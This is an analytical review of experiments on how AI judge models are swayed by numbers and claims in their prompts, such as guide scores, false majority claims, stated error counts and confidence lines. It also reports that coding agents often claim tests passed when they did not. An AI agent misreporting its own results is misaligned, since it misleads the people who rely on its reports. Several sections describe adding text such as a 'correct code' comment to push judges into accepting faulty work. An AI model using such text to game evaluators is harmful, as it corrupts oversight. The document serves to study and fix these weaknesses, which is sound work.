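Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, tested what happens when an AI judge sees a score before it reviews a paper. They used 98 published health papers from a university's internal assessment, which was modelled on the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national research assessment. Two to four specialists had reviewed each paper, and the rounded mean of their scores gave a human reference score from 1 to 4. Llama-3.1-8B, Falcon3-10B and Llama-3.1-405B, all from 2024, wrote reviews and scores.

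The prompt attributed the guide score to SciBERT, a small language model trained on scientific text, rather than to a human reviewer. It instructed the judge to treat the score as a Bayesian prior (a starting estimate) and to adjust it only if the paper contained substantial evidence against it. The results therefore reflect how closely the judge followed this instruction as well as any anchoring on the number itself.

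In the first test, the judge reviewed every paper with guide scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn. The main configuration used Llama-3.1-8B with the full text of each paper and three sampling settings, for a total of 1,176 reviews. The final score equalled the guide score in 31.9% of these reviews, and the correlation between the two was 0.32. The judge never copied all four guide scores for the same paper at the same sampling setting.

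Exact copying was rare in this setting. Across all seven combinations of model and prompt order, the match rate ranged from 31.9% to 48.4%. A judge that ignored the guide would still match it 25% of the time, because one of the four guide scores always equals the score it would have given.

Counting matches with the guide score misses partial shifts, such as a fall from 4 to 3 when the guide score is 1. The correlation of 0.32 includes these shifts, but it isn't an anchoring index. The index is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the final scores and divided by that of the guide scores, which is 1.12. Preiss and Yang don't report the standard deviation of the final scores. If it were 0.6, the index would be 0.32 × 0.6 / 1.12 ≈ 0.17.

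In the second test, the guide score was the human reference score. The table shows how often the judge's score matched the human one and the mean absolute error, the average distance between them in points. Each cell gives the figure without the guide, then with it.

| Judge | Order of the prompt | Exact matches | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | rules, format, paper | 49.0% → 55.1% | 0.544 → 0.456 |
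| Llama-3.1-8B | paper, rules, format | 57.1% → 77.2% | 0.456 → 0.231 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | rules, paper, format | 45.2% → 55.4% | 0.592 → 0.483 |
| Falcon3-10B | rules, format, paper | 53.1% → 72.1% | 0.473 → 0.282 |
| Falcon3-10B | paper, rules, format | 47.3% → 66.7% | 0.537 → 0.333 |
| Falcon3-10B | rules, paper, format | 62.2% → 79.6% | 0.378 → 0.204 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | rules, format, paper | 63.9% → 84.4% | 0.374 → 0.160 |

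Accuracy rose in every row, but the prompt contained the right answer, so any pull toward that answer would raise accuracy. A judge that copied the guide without reading the paper would score 100%. The gains therefore measure how much the guide influenced the judge and don't show how well the judge reviewed.

The errors also give a rough estimate of the anchor's weight, w. Under the weighted-average model, a guide equal to the human score multiplies every error by (1 − w). For Llama-3.1-8B with the first prompt, w is about 1 − 0.456/0.544 = 0.16, and for Llama-3.1-405B it is 0.57. The largest model followed the guide most closely, as the prompt had told it to.

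The guide score was part of the rules. Llama-3.1-8B gained 20 percentage points when the rules came after the paper, but only 6 or 10 when they came before it, perhaps because a long paper then separated the score from the review. Falcon3-10B gained 17 to 19 points regardless of the order.

Some of the changes must be noise. Without the guide, 150 of 294 scores in the main setting differed from the human score. With the guide, 69 of those became right, but 51 of the 144 scores that had been right became wrong, even though the right score was now in the prompt. Random variation probably also produced some of the 69 corrections. The result is clearer for Llama-3.1-405B, where 76 scores were corrected and 16 went from right to wrong.

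A working system would not have the human score and would have to supply a predicted one. Preiss and Yang acknowledge that their test leaves out the uncertainty this adds. If the prediction is wrong, anchoring moves the judge toward the wrong score.

### Better scores with the same gaps in the review

Preiss and Yang also tested whether the reviews used the right evidence. They had another model, Qwen3-32B, split the human reviews into separate points and label each as a reason for a higher or lower score. The same model then rated how well the AI review covered each point, giving 1 for full coverage, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. The table compares reviews whose scores the guide corrected with those whose scores stayed wrong in the same direction.

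| Points in the human reviews | Judge's score without the guide | Coverage, score corrected | Coverage, score still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for a higher score | Too low | 0.761 | 0.787 |
| Scale of the evidence, as a reason for a higher score | Too low | 0.697 | 0.336 |
| All reasons for a lower score | Too high | 0.240 | 0.204 |
| Limited impact | Too high | 0.105 | 0.132 |
| Weak methods | Too high | 0.102 | 0.160 |

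When the guide brought an excessive score down to the human level, the review still covered less than a quarter of the human reviewers' criticisms, hardly more than reviews whose scores stayed too high. Coverage was slightly worse for criticisms of impact and methods, and clearly better only for criticisms of the scale of the evidence.

Preiss and Yang don't report coverage before and after the guide, so the guide may have improved it somewhat. But most of the criticisms were still missing after the scores were corrected.

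The tone of the reviews did change. Where the guide corrected a low score, the share of sentences about strengths minus the share about weaknesses rose by a median of 12.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 where the score stayed too low. Where the guide corrected a high score, the share of sentences calling the work novel or world-leading fell by 6.4 points, compared with a rise of 4.3 where the score stayed too high.

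A guide score can improve a judge's score without improving its evidence, because it contains the reviewers' conclusion but none of their reasons. A guide score of 2 suggests that a paper is weak, but doesn't show whether the sample was too small, the control group was unsuitable or the result has no clinical use. The judge can lower its score from the guide score alone, but it has to find the fault in the paper to name it.

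It can also fill the review with criticisms that fit most papers. Even without a guide, 27.5% of the models' reasons for a lower score concerned limited generalisability, compared with 21.5% of the specialists'. Limited practical impact made up 3.6% of the models' reasons and 14.5% of the specialists'. An author might get the right score from such a review without learning what was wrong with the paper.

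### How much the first review weighs

A meta-review has several ratings to take into account, and the first might act as an anchor for the rest. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning*, tested this on 50 papers from PeerSum, a dataset of reviews from two machine-learning conferences. GPT-4o read all the reviews of a paper, with their scores, and decided whether to accept it. The researchers then estimated how strongly each reviewer's score predicted the decision, using this equation:

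P(accept) = σ(ξ₁s₁ + ξ₂s₂ + … + ξₙsₙ)

Here s₁ is the first reviewer's score, ξ₁ is its weight, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the order of the reviews doesn't matter, the weights should be about equal. The first review had a weight of 0.255 in GPT-4o's decisions and 0.193 in the human committees'.

The equation can't be exactly what the researchers fitted. It has no constant term, so if all the weights were near 0.2, a paper that got 3 out of 10 from each of five reviewers would have a 95% chance of acceptance. They also report using least squares, which fits a straight line instead of this curve, so it is unclear what a weight of 0.255 means in practice.

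Fifty papers are also too few to support the comparison. Chen and colleagues give no standard errors, but a rough calculation is possible. In a logistic regression, which is what the equation describes once it has a constant, the standard error of a weight is at least

1 / (SD × √(n × p × (1 − p)))

where SD is the standard deviation of the first reviewer's scores, n is the number of papers and p is the share accepted. With 50 papers, half of them accepted, and an SD of 1.5 points, this gives 0.19. The difference between GPT-4o and the committees is 0.062, about a third of that. Getting the standard error down to 0.03 would take about 2,000 papers, and PeerSum has 14,993. Least squares would give smaller standard errors, but by a similar calculation the difference would still be only slightly larger than its own standard error.

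Another problem is that the researchers kept the reviews in the order of the dataset, so the first reviewer may have deserved more weight for a reason other than coming first. The human committees don't fully control for this, because they could also use the authors' replies and the discussion, which the model didn't see.

Shuffling the reviews would be a better test, and it needs no human comparison. If reordering the reviews changes the decision more often than rerunning them in the same order does, order affects the decision. The cause could still be the text of the first review rather than its score.

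Chen and colleagues also propose a method in which the model reads one review at a time and resolves conflicts as they arise. It lowered the first review's weight from 0.255 to 0.221, a change too small to mean much with 50 papers.

### When most people are said to prefer one answer

A prompt can also tell the judge what many people think. In the bandwagon test, the prompt falsely claims that most people prefer one of two answers. Ye and colleagues used 150 pairs of answers and added a sentence of the form "90% of people believe that" one of them is better. The table shows how often the judge's verdict changed with the added sentence, and how often it changed when they repeated the original prompt.

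| Judge | Verdict changed after the majority claim | Verdict changed on a plain repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5 | 39.0% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 36.2% | 14.4% |
| ChatGPT | 31.2% | 9.4% |
| GLM-4 | 31.0% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2 | 29.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% | 7.5% |

The claim changed far more verdicts than chance would, although the measure counts changes in either direction. The size of the claimed majority made almost no difference. Averaged over the six judges, about 32% of verdicts changed when it was 60% or 70%, and about 30% when it was 80% or 90%.

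An earlier paper, *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), told models that 0% of people preferred an answer. Most models then made very different choices than when told that a majority preferred it, so the figure had affected them. Vicuna, a small open model, hardly changed its choices, as if it had responded to the words "people prefer" but not to the percentage. The figure seems to matter when it reverses the meaning of the sentence, but not when it only makes a majority larger.

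*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with models that reason before they answer. The prompt falsely attributed the wrong answer to the majority. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on four sets of human preferences and four sets of factual questions.

| Judge | Preferences | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
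| Llama 3.3 70B | −36.5 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −32.5 | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B (reasoning) | −27.8 | −3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | −20.5 | −2.3 |
| GPT-4o | −7.3 | −1.0 |

On one preference set, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 73% to 37%, which is below chance. But it lost less accuracy than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning, on all four preference sets, so Wang and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable.

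Accuracy on the factual questions changed little, perhaps because the judge can work out the answer for itself, but many individual answers did change. In mathematics, average accuracy fell by only 4 points while a third of the answers changed. Without a repeat run on the original prompts, it is impossible to say how many would have changed anyway.

Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce the majority claim's effect on the judges. On one preference set, the claim had lowered accuracy by an average of 17 points, and adding examples of unbiased judging to the prompt raised accuracy by 27 points. The examples must have done more than cancel the claim's effect. Testing the judges with the examples but no claim would show how much more.

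*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger replication, with 500 pairs. A majority claim overturned 43.6% of correct verdicts for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 22.6% for Kimi-K2, 19.5% for Claude-3.7-Sonnet, 15.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 8.8% for o4-mini. These figures include some verdicts that changed at random. The more recent models were generally less affected, but none of the models compared was released in 2026.

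### Deference to people or the pull of a number

A judge might follow other people's ratings because those people may know something it doesn't, or its score might move toward the number it is shown, whoever that number came from. The bandwagon results suggest deference, because a judge choosing between two answers has no scale on which to move toward 90, and a 60% majority influenced it as much as a 90% majority. The guide-score study can't separate the two explanations, because the number came with a named source and an instruction to rely on it.

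One way to isolate deference is to show judges other people's opinions without scores. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) did this in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, where judges scored the same answer from 1 to 5 with and without the opinions of six named people. The six people all supported the correct answer, all supported the same wrong one, or split evenly.

On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher scores when all six people were right and lower scores when they were all wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no effect. The opposite pattern could be contrast, since a partly correct answer looks better next to six wrong ones. It could also be deference, because some of the answers already contained the six people's wrong claim. Guerra and colleagues note that their measure doesn't capture whether the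 answer agrees with the people. Analysing the answers that agree separately from those that disagree would help to distinguish the two explanations.

They also tested how the same claims affected the models that wrote the answers. Attributing the claims to named people lowered the scores of the resulting answers by 0.07 to 0.15 points. Repeating the claims six times without names changed the scores by at most about 0.02 points. The same comparison would work for judges.

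To measure both influences in one experiment, the source and the number have to vary separately. Suppose a judge gives a paper 6 out of 10 in the baseline condition and the following scores in three other versions of the prompt (the numbers are invented):

| Added to the prompt | High version | Low version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers rated the paper 8, or 4 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
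| Three reviewers thought the paper strong, or weak | 6.7 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| A random-number generator produced an 8, or a 4 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 0.4 |

The anchoring index would be 1.8/4 = 0.45 for the reviewers' ratings and 0.4/4 = 0.1 for the random numbers. Most of the shift from the reviewers' ratings would then be deference, since the reviewers' opinions move the score almost as much without a numerical rating. Changing the number of reviewers gives another check. If five reviewers who all gave an 8 raise the score more than one reviewer who gave an 8, the judge is responding to the reviewers, because the rating is the same.

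A model can defer to other reviewers because of social pressure or because they are better informed, which can be a reasonable basis for deference. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) describes group votes in which some prompts made the model's vote public and others stated that its peers had extra information. An AI judge could be tested similarly, with one prompt stating that the other reviewers will see its score and another that they have checked the paper's raw data. If only the second prompt increased the influence of their ratings, the judge would be treating those ratings as evidence.

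## Numbers stated in the task or in the graded answer

Besides other graders' scores, a judge may see a number in the task instructions, such as how many mistakes a text contains, or in the answer itself, such as the author's own rating of its quality. There is a good experiment on the first case but very little evidence on the second.

### Models told how many errors to find

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the grammatical errors in 123 four-sentence passages by learners of English. An annotator had counted between three and seven errors in each passage. The baseline prompt asked only whether the text had any errors. Three other prompts stated that the text contained "exactly" a given number of errors, which was either the true number, two more or two fewer. The models listed the errors they found and then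 gave a total.

The table shows the average reported total minus the annotator's count, followed by the anchoring index.

| Model | No count stated | Two too few | True count | Two too many | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.24 | −1.74 | +0.03 | +2.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.27 | −1.29 | +0.15 | +2.00 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.16 | −1.63 | −0.02 | +1.98 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.86 | −1.68 | −0.02 | +1.85 | 0.88 |
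| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.15 | −2.61 | −2.37 | −2.40 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.75 | −3.03 | −2.83 | −2.89 | 0.04 |

The high and low counts are four errors apart. GPT-4o's total rose by 3.74 errors from the low count to the high count, so its index is 3.74/4 ≈ 0.94. The rise was between 3.3 and 3.7 errors for the four GPT and Claude models, and between 0.1 and 0.2 for the Gemini models. The GPT and Claude models have the highest anchoring indices in this report.

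Another prompt stated that the text had errors but not how many. For every model, it changed the average total by less than one error, so the number mattered much more than the claim that errors existed.

The weighted-average model doesn't describe GPT-5.4 well. With no count stated, GPT-5.4 reported 7.27 errors too many on average. A weight of 0.18 on that judgment and 0.82 on the stated count predicts 0.18 × 7.27 + 0.82 × 2 ≈ 2.95 errors too many when the stated count is two too high. GPT-5.4 instead reported exactly two too many for every passage. The GPT and Claude models repeated the high count exactly in 93% to 100% of their replies, so an index of around 0.9 mostly reflects copying with occasional exceptions.

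The Gemini models never repeated the high count. But they reported two to three errors too few in every condition, so it is hard to tell whether the high count had no effect on them or they just tend to underreport errors. In a follow-up that also asked for a corrected version of the text, 22 to 68 of the 83 replies in each condition didn't include one. Replies cut short by the length limit could explain both problems, but that is a guess.

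Yang also reports an "Anchoring Sensitivity Index", the size of the change from the baseline condition divided by the true number of errors. GPT-5.4 scores highest on this index because its baseline totals were far from the stated counts, but it has the lowest anchoring index of the GPT and Claude models.

### A score that rewards agreement with the prompt

Researchers sometimes score error detection by comparing the number of errors a model reports with the true number. Yang calls this score Count-F1. It counts the smaller number as correct detections and the difference as false alarms or misses, without checking which errors the model found.

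Suppose a passage has 4 errors and the model reports 6. Count-F1 assumes 4 correct detections, 2 false alarms and no misses:

(2 × 4) / (2 × 4 + 2 + 0) = 0.8

In one of the passages, the annotator had marked four errors, including "theirselves", which should have been "themselves". When the prompt gave no count, GPT-4o reported only that error. When the prompt stated that there were six, it reported the same error and five more. Four of these were spaces before punctuation marks, and for the fifth, GPT-4o suggested adding an article before "depression". It still missed the other three marked errors.

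Its Count-F1 for this passage therefore doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, whereas a score based on checking each error would have halved. The first reply had one correct detection and three misses, giving 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. The second had one correct detection, five false alarms and three misses, giving 2 / (2 + 5 + 3) = 0.2.

Yang describes the spaces as nonexistent, but they may have been in the text that GPT-4o received. The standard files for this dataset put a space before each punctuation mark, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported similar spacing errors in another passage when no count was stated. These spaces could also help explain why GPT-5.4 found so many extra errors in the baseline condition. Even so, GPT-4o didn't mention the spaces until it had to find six errors.

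Stating a low count can instead make a model report too few errors. In a passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported eleven when the prompt gave no count and only two when the prompt gave a count of two. The errors it dropped included the obvious misspelling "intesively".

The follow-up tested whether stating the true count also improved the corrections. The models rewrote 83 of the passages in full, and a program extracted their changes and compared them with the corrections of two annotators. Stating the true count raised Count-F1 by an average of 0.22, but raised the score for the corrections by only 0.04. The two scores measure different things, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but the 95% interval for the difference between the two gains was above zero for all six models except Gemini 3.1 Pro.

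The missing rewrites affect the Gemini scores, because a reply without a rewrite counted as having no corrections. Without the two Gemini models, the average gains are 0.25 and 0.04, so the gap doesn't depend on them.

Even a wrong stated count can raise Count-F1. In the main test, GPT-5.4 scored 0.58 when no count was stated and 0.82 when the stated count was two too high. The match between the errors it described and the annotated ones fell slightly, from 0.20 to 0.17.

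On that second measure, all six models did best when the stated count was two below the actual number of errors. The measure gives more weight to avoiding false alarms than to finding every error, so the models probably scored higher by leaving out their more doubtful findings. The follow-up didn't consistently show the same advantage.

Some rubrics turn error counts into grades. If a rubric takes off one mark per error, 3.7 extra reported errors would lower a student's grade by 3.7 marks. A sentence such as "essays at this level usually contain about five errors" might then influence the grade, although nobody seems to have tested the effect of stating a typical number like this.

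### Anchoring or obedience

The sentence "This text contains exactly 6 grammatical error(s)" comes from the person setting the task, who might well know the answer. A human proofreader might also keep looking until they found six errors. Yang points out that the experiment can't separate anchoring from following an instruction or imitating a number in the prompt. Copying a count stated as fact is therefore weak evidence of how a judge would respond to an incidental number.

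Experimenters could separate these explanations by stating in the prompt that a different passage contained six errors or, as in Jhang's experiment on factual estimates, that a random-number generator had produced the number. They could also test a wider range of counts. Yang tested only numbers within two of the true count, so it is unknown whether GPT-5.4 would report 20 errors in four sentences if the prompt stated that number.

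Whether the model anchors on the stated count or obeys it matters less to someone measuring how well it finds errors, because the count reveals part of the answer either way. Yang recommends leaving expected counts out of prompts and checking which errors the model found.

Similar hints occur in practice. In MEDIQA-CORR 2024, a competition to find and correct errors in clinical notes, each note contained one error or none, and the organisers included that fact in the prompt for their GPT-4 baseline. Another team passed one model's guess about where the error was to the model that corrected it. Both designs suit the task, but they make it harder to tell how much of the result comes from reading the note.

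### Figures to check and figures that claim quality

Numbers in the graded answer raise a different problem, because some of them should affect the grade. If a paper reports that a program runs 2.25 times faster, a judge should consider whether that result is important and whether the evidence supports it.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) plants contradictions in manuscripts to test whether models notice them. For example, an abstract might claim a 2.5-fold speed-up when the results still report 2.25. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) uses similar edits, such as adding an unsupported claim of a 7% gain to a paper that found a 5% gain. A careful reviewer should lower the score after such an edit. A judge that ignored all numbers would avoid anchoring on them, but it would miss these errors.

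A line such as "Confidence: 9" or "I would give this essay 18 out of 20" is a claim about the work's quality and adds nothing to the work itself. The claim may still be informative if authors know how good their work is, but the judge can usually assess the work directly.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied only a self-assigned grade, a stated confidence or a claimed number of passed tests in work graded by an AI judge. The closest experiments test an older kind of grader, use claims made in words rather than numbers, or vary whole messages.

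### Stated confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) varied only the number in a test of reward models. Developers train a reward model on pairs of better and worse answers to give any answer a single score. Unlike the judges in the rest of this report, a reward model has no written rubric.

In one experiment, researchers made two copies of the same answer and added a line with a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. The prompt asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10, so the line didn't look out of place. All the reward models they tested tended to prefer the copy with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad. The preference was weaker but still present when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence score.

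When Leng and colleagues put a low confidence score on the better of two different answers and a high one on the worse, reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without the scores. The effect was therefore strong enough to outweigh some real differences in quality. Preferences between identical answers don't show how large the effect is, because the copy with the high score would win every time even if that score added just 0.01 to the reward.

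The identical-answer test compared high confidence scores with low ones but not with answers that had no score, so it can't show whether high confidence raised the reward or low confidence lowered it. The bias also may not be assimilation in the strict sense. The confidence score and the reward are on different scales, so an anchoring index can't be calculated, and the reward models may simply have learned that confident answers are usually better.

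Leng and colleagues reduced the bias by training reward models further on examples that favoured high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Two retrained models then preferred low confidence on bad answers, though their preference for high confidence on good answers also weakened.

Prompted judges also respond to wording that expresses how confident an answer is. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that AI judges were biased against answers containing such wording. Human judges were almost unaffected, and their accuracy was 87.3% with confident wording or no such wording and 87.0% with uncertain wording.

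### Code that calls itself correct

A graded program can also contain a comment about its own quality. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, added the comment "correct code" to programs and changed nothing else. The programs were answers to 200 problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect answer per problem. The table shows how often each of four of the six judges accepted the Python programs without and with the comment.

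| Judge | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 92.2% | 36.9% → 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 88.1% | 36.5% → 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 82.8% | 19.3% → 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% → 83.3% | 16.5% → 41.9% |

The comment made every judge more lenient, but not always less accurate. Without the comment, Llama 3.1 70B rejected about half of the correct programs. The comment led it to accept so many more of them that its average accuracy on correct and incorrect programs rose from 66% to 71%. GPT-4o was already lenient, and its average accuracy fell from 74% to 72%. A check of overall accuracy could therefore miss the effect, even though the share of incorrect programs that Llama accepted more than doubled.

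Moon and colleagues then asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before giving a verdict. The comment now raised its acceptance of incorrect programs by 7 percentage points instead of 12. However, writing test cases also lowered its average accuracy without the comment from 72% to 67%.

*Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) reports that adding exaggerated statements to a research paper raised its average score from 85.8 to 88.4. The system scored only one paper, five times in each condition, so the result is weak evidence about other papers.

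Neither experiment involved a number. A follow-up could replace the comment "correct code" with "passes 9 of 10 tests" in one version and "passes 3 of 10 tests" in another, and omit the comment in a third. If both claims raised acceptance by the same amount, the judge would be responding to the mention of tests rather than to the number that passed.

### Claimed test results

A coding agent, a model that edits software by itself, often finishes with a message saying what it did and whether the tests passed. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested whether these messages lead judges to accept bad code. The judges saw the code changes alone, the changes with the agent's final message, or the changes with a placebo message. The experiment covered 21 agents and 100 tasks, with GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judges.

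Li had predicted that the agent's message would make judges accept more changes that failed the real tests. None of the three judges showed a significant increase, and all three adjusted p-values were 1.0. The result may differ from that of the "correct code" experiment because these judges are newer, but the tasks and the added text were also different. The test estimated the average effect of whole messages, so if only some of them claimed a specific test result, it could have missed a small effect of those claims.

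Judges can also misjudge an agent's success when the agent writes no confident closing message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could tell real successes from failures that looked like successes. On customer-service tasks, no judge scored above 0.65 on AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing. On a second benchmark, where the agents wrote no closing messages, GPT-4o's best result was 0.54.

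The more often agents make false claims, the less a claimed test result should count. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten fixes that AI agents had reported, and 40% of the claims about code failed. The sample is small, so the true rate could easily be a quarter or a half.

An invented example shows why a claim can be weak evidence even if most claims are true. Suppose 60% of an agent's solutions work. The agent reports that all tests pass for 95% of the working solutions and 80% of the broken ones. Among solutions with such a report, the share that work is

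(0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.80) ≈ 0.64

The report should raise the judge's estimate only from 60% to 64%. If the agent made the claim for only 10% of broken solutions, the estimate would rise to 93%. A judge that sees a single answer can't measure these rates, so running the tests is much better than deciding how far to trust the claim.

A claimed accuracy rate for the answer's source might also influence a judge. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that when models read each other's messages, stated reliability influenced the reader more than credentials did, but the study didn't involve grading.

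### An experiment on self-assigned grades

A self-assigned grade would be the easiest of these claims to test for anchoring, because it can use the same scale as the judge. Researchers could end one version of an essay with "I would give this essay 12 out of 20" and another with "I would give this essay 18 out of 20". They would also need a version without the line, and two in which 12 and 18 appear as page numbers. Comparing the anchoring indices for the two pairs would show how much of the shift in the judge's score comes from the author's opinion and how much from the number alone.

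The experiment should include essays of different quality, since a judge may rely more on the author's self-assigned grade when it is unsure of its own. It should also compare the score an essay receives with each self-assigned grade to the score it receives without one. If low self-assigned grades reduced the score more than high ones raised it, the main effect would be to penalise modest authors.

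## Why a visible number changes the score

A judge model's score can move toward a visible number for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. For example, if the model treats an earlier score as evidence, the prompt needs to include information about how reliable that score is, whereas if the model is repeating digits from its prompt, those digits need to be removed.

### Four explanations

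The most charitable explanation is that the judge is reasonably using the earlier score as evidence. That score carries information about the answer, so a judge whose own assessment is uncertain should give it some weight.

Another explanation is that the judge is following an implied instruction. People rarely put a number in a prompt for no reason, so the judge may take it as a hint about the result they want. The models that repeated a stated error count almost every time may have done this.

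The number may also change the score through copying, or priming. Language models tend to repeat what is in their context, so a "3" in the prompt may make "3" a more likely next token, whatever the number refers to.

Finally, the number or the words around it may change the judge's standard. If the prompt mentions a failed attempt, the judge might apply the same rubric more strictly. Judges' standards do seem easy to change. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that natural-looking edits to a rubric lowered accuracy in the targeted area by up to 27.9% without changing the rubric's criteria or the benchmark results.

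These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Effect of an unrelated number, such as a ticket number | Effect of making the earlier score more extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Use of evidence | None | A larger shift, until the score looks like a mistake |
| Implied instruction | None, unless the prompt seems to ask for that number | Depends on what the prompt seems to ask for |
| Copying | A shift toward the number | More scores that begin with the anchor's own digit |
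| Changed standard | Probably none | Little difference, if the score still signals a failure |

### How much weight an earlier score deserves

Suppose a judge reads an answer and arrives at 4.4, with an error variance of 0.25, which means it is typically off by half a point. It also sees an earlier score of 3.0 from a rougher grader, with an error variance of 1. The best estimate weights each score by its precision, which is 1 divided by the error variance. The precisions are 4 and 1, so the estimate is

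(4 × 4.4 + 1 × 3.0) / (4 + 1) = 4.12

This is the weighted-average model from the start of the report with w = 0.2. A weight of that size therefore does not prove a mistake.

The calculation assumes that the two graders make independent errors. If they are copies of the same model, they probably share some blind spots. With error variances v₁ for the judge and v₂ for the earlier score, and a covariance c between the errors, the best weight for the earlier score is

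w = (v₁ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, c is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 and w is 0, so a moderately similar earlier grader adds nothing in this example.

The earlier score's weight should also shrink if the writer has revised the answer. Suppose revisions change an answer's quality by an amount with a variance of 1.5. The earlier score's error variance for the new draft is then 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so its precision is 0.4. Its weight falls to 0.4/4.4 ≈ 0.09, and the estimate rises to 4.27. If revisions usually improve the text, the judge should also add the expected improvement to the earlier score of 3.0 before weighting it.

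A random number carries no information about the answer, so its weight should be 0 and the score should stay at 4.4. But the judges that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested had no way to detect that their earlier scores were random. If a judge assigned a 70% probability to the 3.0 being genuine, even after accounting for the gap between that score and its own reading, its best estimate would be 0.7 × 4.12 + 0.3 × 4.4 ≈ 4.20. That estimate would not be plainly irrational, although it would be less accurate than the score the judge would have given without seeing the number.

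This explanation also predicts larger shifts when the judge is less certain, which fits the results from batches and long conversations. But the other explanations predict the same thing, because any small influence can change a choice between two nearly equal options.

### The probability of each digit

The best evidence on how a score changes comes from the digit probabilities that Kapetanovic and colleagues recorded for GPT-4.1 on the creative-writing answer. When the prompt included an earlier score and an attempt number, the probability that the new score began with "5" fell from 0.926 to 0.000, and the probability that it began with "4" rose from 0.074 to 1.000. Since 0.000 is a rounded figure for a probability below 0.0005, the odds went from about 12 to 1 in favour of "5" to at least 2,000 to 1 against it.

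It barely mattered whether the earlier score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. Each extra point changed the two probabilities by about 0.0002, a pattern the researchers call "threshold-like".

Simple copying can't explain this result. None of the four earlier scores begins with a 4, and the probability of "3" stayed at 0.000 even though two of them begin with a 3.

The pattern also seems to contradict the weighted-average model, which predicts a bigger fall for a lower anchor. But the first digit is too coarse a measure to show this. The mean score fell from 5.00 to 4.358, and the earlier scores averaged 2.475, so the model needs a weight of

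(5.00 − 4.358) / (5.00 − 2.475) ≈ 0.25

With that weight, it predicts scores of 3.98, 4.24, 4.49 and 4.72 for the four earlier scores. The last three begin with a 4, and the first is only 0.02 below 4. A moderate pull toward the anchor would produce nearly the same first digits as a flat deduction. The mean score given after each earlier score would distinguish the two, but Kapetanovic and colleagues report only the digit probabilities by anchor size for this answer.

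They repeated the test on three Llama models and found much weaker effects:

| Judge | Change in mean score | Probability of "4" without metadata | With metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.120 | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.018 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The two larger models hardly responded to the metadata, so they provide no evidence about whether the earlier score's size or its presence matters. Llama-3.2-3B partly resembles GPT-4.1, but the score's size may have mattered more for it. Its probability of "4" fell by 0.0085 for each extra point in the earlier score, or about 0.025 between 1.0 and 3.9, which is more than the average change of 0.018. A pull toward the anchor predicts the opposite. The effect is tiny, and a little copying could explain it, since the two highest earlier scores begin with a 3.

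### A warning that removed the slope but not the fall

With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1's grade for the relativity summary rose by 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score. Under the weighted-average model, this slope is the anchor's weight, so it also predicts how far the mean grade will fall below the baseline. The table compares that prediction with the actual fall for the three prompts.

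| Prompt | Slope per anchor point | Fall predicted from the slope | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.267 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.506 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Warning to disregard metadata | −0.007 | −0.01 | 0.46 |

The model fits the plain prompt well, but it predicts too large a drop in the score with step-by-step reasoning and fails completely with the warning. Under the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer mattered, yet the summary still lost almost half a point.

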